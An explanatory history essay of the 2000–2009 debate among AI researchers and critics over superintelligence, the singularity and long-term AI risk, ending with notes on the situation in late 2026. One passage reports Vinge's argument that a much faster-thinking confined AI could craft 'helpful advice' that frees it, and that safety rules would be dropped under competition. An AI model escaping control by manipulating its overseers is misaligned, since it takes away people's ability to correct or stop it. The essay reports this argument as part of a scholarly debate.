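# What AI researchers thought of superintelligence and long-term AI risk, 2000–2009

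## What did Bill Joy warn of in 2000, and how did computer scientists answer?

Superintelligence means a machine or other mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. In 2000 nobody had built even human-level artificial intelligence (AI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Discussion of what might lie beyond it came mostly from science fiction, futurist books and a few AI researchers. Over the next ten years the subject moved into magazines and academic journals, and in 2008 the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on it. People discussed whether superintelligence was possible and how soon it might arrive. They also discussed long-term risk, which means harm from future, much more capable AI, especially the loss of human control over it,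 rather than from systems already in use.

Bill Joy brought both questions to a wide audience with an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy was a computer architect, not an AI researcher, and he took most of his premises about intelligent machines from other people.

### The ideas Joy inherited

The oldest is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

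Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, quoted Good at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993, later also known as *What is the Singularity?*), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biology. He used "singularity" for the point at which smarter minds would drive progress and old models of the world would stop working, so that nobody living before it could foresee what would follow. He recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982, in an account reprinted in a science-fiction dictionary's entry *Singularity*.

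Other authors have used "singularity" differently. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam remembered John von Neumann saying that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in human history. Vinge pointed out that von Neumann appears to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, gave two analogies for the name. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly. Good's explosion is a mechanism, and Vinge's singularity is the effect such a mechanism would have on anyone's ability to predict.

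The discussion stayed within small groups in the 1990s. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to criticise the idea, including Good and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Thirteen sent comments, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts.

Two books published in 1999 found a larger readership. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with their technology. In *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would eventually succeed humans. Moravec's forecast was harder to dismiss because he was a mainstream AI researcher with a long record in one of the field's leading laboratories.

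### Joy's argument

Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design several microprocessors. Joy (2000) recalled in *Why the future doesn't need us* that in all that work he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. His unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and came away with part of the new book in typescript.

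Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics have self-replication in common. A bomb goes off only once, but an engineered virus, molecular machine or robot that can copy itself may become many. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying is a familiar nuisance that at worst takes down a machine or a service. He warned that it could do far greater damage in the physical world.

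Joy also warned that the new technologies would let a small group, or one person, cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, because they would need no large facilities or rare materials. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He feared that genetics could be used to engineer a plague deliberately, and that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", tiny replicators that would spread faster than natural life can and destroy the biosphere.

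Joy's case for dangerous robots depended on faster hardware. He had long expected Moore's law, the regular exponential improvement of computer chips, to reach physical limits around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics led him to expect another thirty years of improvement. Machines in 2030 would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This assumes that power doubles every eighteen months, which gives twenty doublings in thirty years, or a factor of about 1.05 million. Joy thought that would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had described. An intelligent robot might exist by 2030, he wrote, and from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. This is the least developed part of the essay, because Joy knew a great deal about how fast chips improve but did not explain how computing power turns into intelligence.

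Joy took one account of how people might lose control from a long passage quoted in Kurzweil's book. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. In the passage, people willingly hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If a small elite keeps control instead, everybody else becomes superfluous. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw merit in the reasoning. He also took an economic version from Moravec, in which robot industries in a completely free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

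Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the colonists. Defensive shields, such as the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, might attack what they were meant to protect. Joy instead proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He conceded that his own proposal would be harder to carry out, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and civil and military uses were hard to separate. Inspectors would need unprecedented access, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need something like a Hippocratic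 oath.

Robotics was the most distant of the three dangers in Joy's essay, though people now tend to remember the essay as being about AI. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, listed the dangers in order of arrival, with engineered pathogens close at hand, nanotechnological replicators at least one decade off and probably more than two, and robots more intelligent than people last.

### The Stanford symposium

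On 1 April 2000, shortly after the *Wired* essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The university's computer science department was among the sponsors. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, described the books by Kurzweil and Moravec as "not the works of crackpots". An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), estimated that between 700 and 800 people came.

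Kurzweil and Moravec expected fast progress. Moravec described the steps in a talk transcribed by organism.earth. In 1979, a research robot at Stanford had needed about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By the time of the talk, computers could execute a billion instructions per second, which on Moravec's scale roughly matched the brain of a guppy. He expected a robot vacuum cleaner that could map a house before 2010, and a general-purpose household robot comparable to a lizard perhaps as early as 2010. About ten years later would come a mouse-like generation that could learn from experience, followed by one that rehearsed its actions in simulation, and then one that could reason. He expected the whole progression to take thirty or forty years.

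John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection), thought this far too quick. He said that researchers understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without better theory. Fusion power, he said, had stalled for the same reason despite five decades of work and billions of dollars. John Koza, who invented a related method called genetic programming, said that when he had tried to evolve a program to match perhaps a second's worth of human perception or thought, the search had taken about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on ordinary computers. One reply, which Kurzweil made about his own speech-recognition software, is that a program has to learn a skill only once, after which anyone can copy it.

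The speakers divided differently over what to do. Koza gave Joy some support even though he expected slow progress, while Kurzweil and Moravec opposed relinquishment even though they expected the machines soon. A speaker's view of when the machines would arrive was thus a poor guide to how much they worried him.

The speakers were not a representative sample of scientific opinion either. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the deck, according to the Ceptual Institute report. Linksvayer (2000), who described the event for another mailing list, explained that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. No one on stage represented the position of the philosopher John Searle, who had told Kurzweil in that hotel bar that robots could not be conscious.

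### Could anyone build such machines?

The fullest reply from inside the computer industry came twelve days later, from John Seely Brown, director of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps as trivial once somebody has taken the first. Their examples were the leaps from genetic engineering to a plague, from computer simulations of nanomachines to nanomachines out of control, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species.

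That is a fair criticism of Joy's "small step", but it does not show which of the later steps will be hard. Brown and Duguid made a separate argument about robots. They wrote that robots suffer from an "inability to learn in any significant way", and that without learning they will lack common sense for a long time to come. In their view, computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language or social skills of a five-year-old. This was a reasonable description of the machines of 2000, but reassurance about 2030 required a further reason to think that machines would remain unable to learn. The only reason they gave was the slow progress so far, and progress in machine learning has since been faster.

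Kurzweil thought such critics made the opposite mistake from the one they mocked. He argued that people project the current pace of change forward in a straight line, although the pace grows exponentially, so they expect too much in the short run and too little in the long run. He took Moore's law to mean that computer power quadruples every 24 months, which would multiply it by about a billion over thirty years, roughly a thousand times Joy's figure of a million.

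Neither figure settles the dispute, which was about how much capability better hardware would bring. Vinge later described the pessimistic possibility that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each million-fold gain in hardware would then add only the same fixed amount of capability, and Kurzweil's curves could all be right without the singularity arriving. Vinge (2010) found that computing was still on the hardware path Moravec had drawn, but Holland had never disputed that part of the forecast.

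Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, doubted that society would fund superhuman robots. At a conference there on 19 October 2000, described in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), he said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not see society investing "billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities". He did not say that such robots were impossible. He assumed that somebody would have to pay for superhuman ability as a goal in its own right, but Moravec had described a route on which ordinary sales could fund each step. In Moravec's account, a company buys a slightly better cleaning machine because it saves wages, the sales pay for the next model, and a firm that declines to automate loses business to one that does.

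Reddy was in a minority that day. The magazine's reporter found mostly "true believers", who argued less about whether machines would outthink people than about whether such machines would obey. David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured, made the clearest objection of principle. He held that no computer would think until it could reproduce the whole range of the mind, including emotion and dreams. That is a condition for thinking as humans do, but a machine might be dangerous without meeting it.

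### Could people keep control of them?

Other replies accepted Joy's technological predictions, at least for the sake of argument, but disputed his view that people had little control over where technology took them. This was the main part of Brown and Duguid's argument. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable a year before Brown and Duguid wrote, but consumers were now boycotting them and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid thought that technology and society shape each other and that Joy had looked only at the technology.

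Brown and Duguid's nuclear example is less comforting than they suggested, because power stations are large and easy to find, while Joy was concerned about work that needs no large facility. His essay also describes how efforts at international nuclear control failed after 1945, and how both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs by 1955. Brown and Duguid add that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells helped to prevent the futures they predicted by raising the alarm, and they thank Joy for doing the same. If warnings like Joy's are part of how society protects itself, that protection is no reason to discount them. Their complaint that he had thought little about how to respond is also hard to reconcile with the pages his essay spends on treaties and verification.

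Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, asked who would do the steering. He disagreed with most of Joy's analysis and did not believe that technologists were inevitably creating monsters. He still welcomed the essay because he thought the people who build a technology have a professional duty to consider its social effects. He added that scientists who left the matter to politicians and pundits would deserve what they got.

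Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. His answer is known only from Joy's report. Hillis was speaking of humans merging with robots, so he did not address plagues or gray goo. Vinge also saw an advantage in gradual change. He distinguished a "soft takeoff" lasting years from a "hard takeoff" that might be over in less than 100 hours, and found reasons for hope only in the soft kind, where people have time to react. But the Kaczynski passage also describes a gradual process, in which people lose the ability to turn the machines off by getting used to them.

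At Stanford, Moravec said the chance of stopping these technologies was essentially zero, because they need no special materials and give every competitor an advantage. He relied on defences instead. If someone released an engineered disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to work on countermeasures as had worked on making it, though he acknowledged there might be considerable damage first.

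Kurzweil developed this argument in the most detail. He accepted that Joy's dangers were real, and often defended their feasibility against sceptics, but he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of a general trend towards smaller devices and that many separate projects pursue it, so there is no single programme to cancel. A ban, he said, would deny treatment to the sick and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would forgo devices able to replicate in the natural environment, and replicators would have to get their instructions from a secure central server rather than store them internally. Regulators, police surveillance and purpose-built technical defences would guard against the remaining dangers. As evidence he cited computer viruses,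 whose damage he estimated at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

The virus comparison shows that defenders can keep up with a threat that repeatedly does modest harm, but Joy worried about accidents that would be catastrophic even if they happened only once. Kurzweil replied that people would defend themselves far more vigorously against something lethal. That is plausible, but they might still act too late. He also admitted that the server scheme cannot work for ordinary biology, the most immediate danger.

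Kurzweil also left a larger gap, because he didn't explain how to restrain a machine that can outthink the people guarding it. His summary of Joy's fears includes robots more intelligent than people, and he asks who could count on them to stay friendly, but his two concrete rules deal with replicating devices and his other safeguards don't fill the gap. Vinge had already argued in 1993 that confinement would fail. He compared it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought rules built into the machine would fail too, because any strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour the versions without them. Nobody who answered Joy in 2000 addressed this argument. In his 2010 notes, Vinge took it for granted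 that people would no longer be in charge and discussed why machines might tolerate them. Returning to Joy's title, he suggested that the future may need us after all, since machines would be wise to keep humans as a backup in case of disaster.

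## Why did AI researchers doubt Kurzweil's singularity?

Kurzweil made the full case for his forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), five years after answering Joy. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He used the word "singularity" more loosely than Vinge had. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes his definition, a "future period" when technology changes so fast and so deeply that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition doesn't require the future to be unpredictable, and Kurzweil made many predictions about it.

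Kurzweil argued that the computing power a given sum could buy was growing faster than exponentially, because the exponent was growing too. On that curve, according to the website Fourmilab, about $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2020. He thought machines would also need the right software, which he proposed to copy from the brain. Because scanners were improving exponentially as well, he expected researchers to work out what each region of the brain does and reproduce it in a machine. By 2029, he predicted, such a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil expected machines to improve their own designs after that, but he based his date for the singularity, 2045, on the growth of hardware. He expected new machine intelligence in that year to be a billion times as powerful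 as all the human intelligence of 2005.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked this reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's leading journals. He was hardly hostile to the idea of machine minds, and his book *Mind and Mechanism* gave a computational account of consciousness. Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company and worked mostly outside the field's established laboratories, defended much of Kurzweil's case in the same journal in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). In June 2008, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* brought the dispute to a larger technical readership by devoting an issue to the singularity, with long articles for and against and brief verdicts from well-known technologists.

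### Faster computers do not supply the software

McDermott objected that Kurzweil had given no proof that a singularity was coming, according to Proulx's (2007) summary of the exchange. Although no forecast can be proved, the objection has force because Kurzweil, like Joy before him, knew more about chips than about how they could be made into minds. Goertzel conceded part of this. He thought Kurzweil was too confident and wanted him to give confidence intervals for his dates, since people tend to be surer than they should be. He preferred to lay out several scenarios, including steady incremental progress, a dead end, a "Skynet scenario" and Kurzweil's own, which he found plausible.

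The magazine's writers were less polite. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, both compared the belief to the rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Glenn Zorpette's IEEE Spectrum editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, mocked people who forecast marvels within a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". He was questioning their motives, mainly those of people who hoped to upload their minds into computers and live forever. But he also called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer, and thought that people would someday re-create its functions, though perhaps not for 400 years.

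In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, attacked the extrapolation itself by denying that technology in general was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and over those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. He may well have been right about daily life, but that has little bearing on AI, because computing power was still growing exponentially. As a reader commented beneath the online version, a history of general acceleration would support the singularity but is not necessary for it.

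Nordmann made a stronger argument when he questioned whether other fields would progress as chips had. Moore's law lasted, he argued, partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Neuroscience had no such plan. With brain–machine interfaces, for example, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit. To remove that burden, researchers would need to know how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and raising the bit rate doesn't provide that knowledge.

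Vinge had the last word in *The Singularity* and conceded more than Kurzweil had. He wrote that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment". He claimed only that the trends made a singularity possible, and said its arrival depended on whether programmers could keep exploiting faster chips. He still kept 2030 as his latest likely date, and he added a fifth route to superhuman intelligence, a network of the world's embedded processors, to the four he had named in 1993. With so many routes, a failure in AI would not refute his prediction, but the prediction also became vague. Vinge admitted that if the internet and its users together became the superhuman mind, people might still argue about whether anything had happened.

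### Nobody understood the brain

Kurzweil knew that critics would point to the software. He answered them on both software and the brain in a chapter of replies, which *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* partly reprints. He argued, among other things, that the human genome, which holds the brain's initial design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, and he thought engineers could manage a design of that size. But a short design can still be very hard to carry out. The genome works only inside a living cell, and a newborn's brain needs years of experience before it can do what an adult's does.

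The science journalist John Horgan reported in *Spectrum* that neuroscientists were far from working out the brain's design. He gave the usual estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which assumes a quadrillion synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) each handling ten signals a second. Horgan expected supercomputers to exceed that rate within a decade. They did so in 2011, but nobody had a program that would turn one into a mind. Neuroscientists did not know the code in which neurons represent information. Some thought that the timing of signals mattered as well as their rate, and others thought the code might involve large groups of neurons firing in step. The neurobiologist Steven Rose doubted the speed estimate because he suspected that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, which might make its computing power many orders of magnitude greater.

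McDermott's objection would hold even if the scanners worked perfectly. He argued that researchers could copy a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence. A working copy would already be human-level AI, whether or not anyone understood it, but it would be no cleverer than the person copied, and its makers would not know how to improve it. The objection therefore weakens Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 more than his forecast of human-level AI in 2029. Kurzweil's defenders can reply that researchers could stop, alter and rerun a copy as often as they liked, and would probably learn from it faster than from a living brain.

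Goertzel thought that AI might arrive without any of this. He proposed putting learning programs into online virtual worlds, where thousands of people would teach them for free. His example was a talking parrot in *Second Life*, which was popular at the time. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits and a built-in motive to use language correctly, and it would learn from conversations with people it met. Later there might be virtual babies. Such programs would lack the inborn biases that help a child learn, but they would have far more teachers. Goertzel expected this to work sooner than a full emulation of the brain. He was right that language could come before brain emulation and that programs could learn it from very large numbers of people. The parrots proved unnecessary, because the language models that later led the field learned mostly from text that people had already written.

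Much of the debate was about consciousness instead. In *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), KurzweilAI's transcript of a November 2006 event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Kurzweil and David Gelernter argued over whether people could build conscious machines or only "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'". This question matters less to the forecast than it may seem, because a superintelligent machine could design a better one without being conscious, and Good's intelligence explosion requires only that.

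### "A period, not an event"

The moderator that evening was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who then directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Among the *Spectrum* contributors, his view carried the most weight as a judgment from mainstream AI research. Unlike Nordmann, Brooks (2008) wrote in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* that people are machines made of biomolecules, so engineers could in principle build something equally intelligent, and even conscious, from silicon and steel. But he strongly suspected that this would not happen before 2030.

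Brooks disputed that the singularity would arrive suddenly, in a "big bang" that produced a human-level machine. He expected machines to become more intelligent one generation after another, driven by ordinary commercial and social forces, and the singularity to be "a period, not an event". IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* records that he had used that phrase in the title of a conference talk the year before.

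He also said what was missing. A true human-level AI would need at least the following:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old child
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Brooks thought it might take ten years, or a hundred, to build a machine with all four of these children's abilities. He deliberately set a modest goal. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, yet no robot could find a shoe in an untidy bedroom and put it on. Brooks also allowed that some essential part of intelligence might not be computation at all, and that researchers would then need a new conceptual framework. Vinge accepted that this would be a "showstopper" if true. He answered with an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do were once a continent that machines had already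 flooded down to an archipelago, and asked whether any of the remaining islands was safe.

Brooks and Kurzweil disagreed less than the slogan suggests. Kurzweil had also called the singularity a period, and both men expected people to merge with their machines. Their earliest dates for human-level AI were a year apart. They differed in how confident they were about the timing, with Kurzweil giving a single date and Brooks a range of ninety years.

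Brooks thought the merger of people and machines meant that machines would not take over from "us", because by then no purely biological "us" would remain. He expected people to stay a step ahead by putting each new technology into their own heads and bodies. This works only if implants improve at least as fast as freestanding machines. Brooks gave no reason to expect that, and surgery is slower to develop than software. By late 2026, brain implants were still medical devices for a small number of patients, while AI systems had spread without requiring surgery.

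### Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

Finally, McDermott thought the last stage of Kurzweil's story, in which machines increase their own abilities without limit, was unrealistic. Goertzel found McDermott's arguments against self-improving AI unconvincing. Self-improvement must have a limit somewhere, but the limit might be far above human ability, so its existence matters less than whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

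The following illustration is an invented one, not taken from McDermott or Goertzel. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of the machines that design the next machines. Suppose it starts at 1 and grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵖ

where *p* measures how much a gain in intelligence helps with further gains. If *p* is 1/2, machines four times as intelligent make progress only twice as fast. If *p* is 1, they make progress four times as fast, and if *p* is 2, sixteen times. The solutions are (1 + *t*/2)² for *p* = 1/2, *e*ᵗ for *p* = 1 and 1/(1 − *t*) for *p* = 2.

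| Time | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last column only means that something outside the equation would have to stop the growth. The three cases look much alike early on, and anyone measuring progress at *t* = 0.5 would struggle to tell which one applied. Even the slowest case eventually reaches 36, so diminishing returns are a much weaker argument against superintelligence than against an explosion.

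A computer scientist writing for CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, considered even worse returns, where intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence would then rise like *t* log *t*, only slightly faster than a straight line. Chess programs show returns of this kind, and he found it very plausible that machine design does too. He thought the burden of proof was on anyone who, like Good, calls the intelligence explosion unquestionable.

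### The objections in late 2026

Of Brooks's four abilities, machines have clearly achieved language, since models hold long conversations, translate and write essays, which no four-year-old does. They have nearly achieved object recognition. In the *Spectrum* issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed asking a machine to describe what is happening in a picture, and said that none came close to doing so. Models now do this routinely, although a toddler needs far fewer examples to learn a new kind of object. The evidence on social understanding is more mixed. Models do well on written questions about what people believe, want or resent, but an eight-year-old also copes with a playground, where people move and interrupt. Dexterity is the least advanced. Robots handle selected objects well in settings prepared for them, but none has shown the range of a six-year-old,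 who can dress, cut paper and open an unfamiliar packet. Brooks remained doubtful, and wrote in a later essay that human-level AI was possible in principle but much further away than many pundits claimed.

The critics were right that hardware alone would not be enough. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the contributions of model design and training data at a small scale. It combined the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and compared the results at the same computing budget. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Kurzweil was right that the software would come, but he expected it to come from studying the brain, and much of the gain came from better data.

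Diminishing returns remain the most serious of the old objections. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He points out that even exponential growth is slower than an explosion requires. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Advocates usually need sustained hyperbolic growth (*p* = 2). World population once seemed to grow that way, and in a model published in 1960, it reached infinity by 2026.

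Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. David Chalmers, a later philosopher who defended the explosion, had argued that a small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can make a large difference to what someone designs. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad replies that this shows such leaps happen at some moments, but an explosion would need them at every moment. His chip example could also support the opposite conclusion. The industry overcame falling productivity by adding researchers, and if AI can do research, a company can add researchers by buying computers. It is unclear whether they would multiply faster than the problems get harder.

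Companies have begun to publish relevant data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses that record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen portion of OpenAI's code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

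AI-assisted research might produce this pattern, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. METR's two straight lines also show a single change of speed, whereas an explosion would require the speed to keep rising. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, makes a similar point about a broader index of abilities. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies were adopting the same training method at different times, and doubts that AI coding assistants caused the later jump.

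The measures also give conflicting results. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the break in OpenAI's prediction record does not appear in two general indexes of capability. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use a longer output. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the prediction score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to OpenAI's. He wants such measures to help companies avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", the process that McDermott had thought unrealistic.

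## How widely was the doubt shared, and who dissented?

The nearest thing to a census of opinion comes from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006 that marked fifty years of AI research. The organisers asked the audience 39 multiple-choice questions, including one about the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

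The organisers did not publish these results, and some who later quoted them did not know how many people had voted. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the full count from the organisers and printed it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 votes, each of the two sceptical answers received 50. Fourteen people chose 26 to 50 years, three chose 11 to 25, and six chose within ten. Kurzweil told the same conference that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many of those present disagreed. Only nine voters (7 per cent) expected a machine to simulate every aspect of intelligence in that time, which is a harder goal than passing the test.

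Taken literally, two in five voters (50 of 123) rejected the conjecture on which the founders had started the field, that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Some of them probably didn't mean to, because on another question only 15 of 110 people said that researchers would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The words "every aspect" in the first question may explain the difference. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, a page from a project that collects AI forecasts, reports a suggestion by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that some voters took that question to include consciousness.

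Muehlhauser also suspected that many of the voters were students. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend, enough to cast perhaps a third of the votes. However, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the voters as a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers". The published figures do not separate students from professors, so it is unclear which group was more doubtful.

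Five participants in the original 1956 Dartmouth project came back, and they disagreed too. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to plan more and take account of feelings by then, but not to reach human level. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination, and hoped that people would always dominate them. Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Marvin Minsky said that progress needed a few bright researchers with their own ideas, and complained that too many students went into business or law instead. McCarthy and Solomonoff were more hopeful than four-fifths of the voters.

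### The answer depended on whom the pollsters asked

*IEEE Spectrum* chose its respondents more loosely. In its 2008 singularity issue, the report by Zorpette and Horgan ends with statements the magazine collected from ten well-known people. Two of them worked on machine intelligence. Hofstadter modelled mental processes on computers, and Jeff Hawkins ran a company developing a computer memory system based on the human neocortex. Jim Fruchterman, a pioneer of software that reads printed text, could also be counted under a broad definition. The others were the psychologist Steven Pinker, the chip executives Gordon Moore and T. J. Rodgers, the computer designer Gordon Bell, the simulation builder John Casti, and the investors Eric Hahn and Esther Dyson.

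Five of them rejected the singularity or put it far off, three found it plausible, and two mostly discussed something else. Pinker, the bluntest, wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it will come, and cited the domed cities and jet packs people imagined when he was a child. That is a fair warning about visions of the future, but Kurzweil had also offered trends. Moore, whose law Kurzweil relied on, called himself a sceptic but said he did not know why. He thought machines would struggle to match everything evolution had produced, including the use of the fingers, even if they became intellectually more capable than people.

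Hawkins expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and perhaps quickly, so he was not a sceptic about superintelligence. When he said the singularity would "never happen", he meant runaway growth in intelligence, which he thought would run short of matter, energy and time.

The earliest dates came from people who had chosen to work on human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. The rest included researchers from companies and independent institutes, a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a machine a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020,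 a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The surveyors told respondents who asked about the test to imagine that it lasted an hour, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of a machine doing research worthy of a Nobel prize was 2045.

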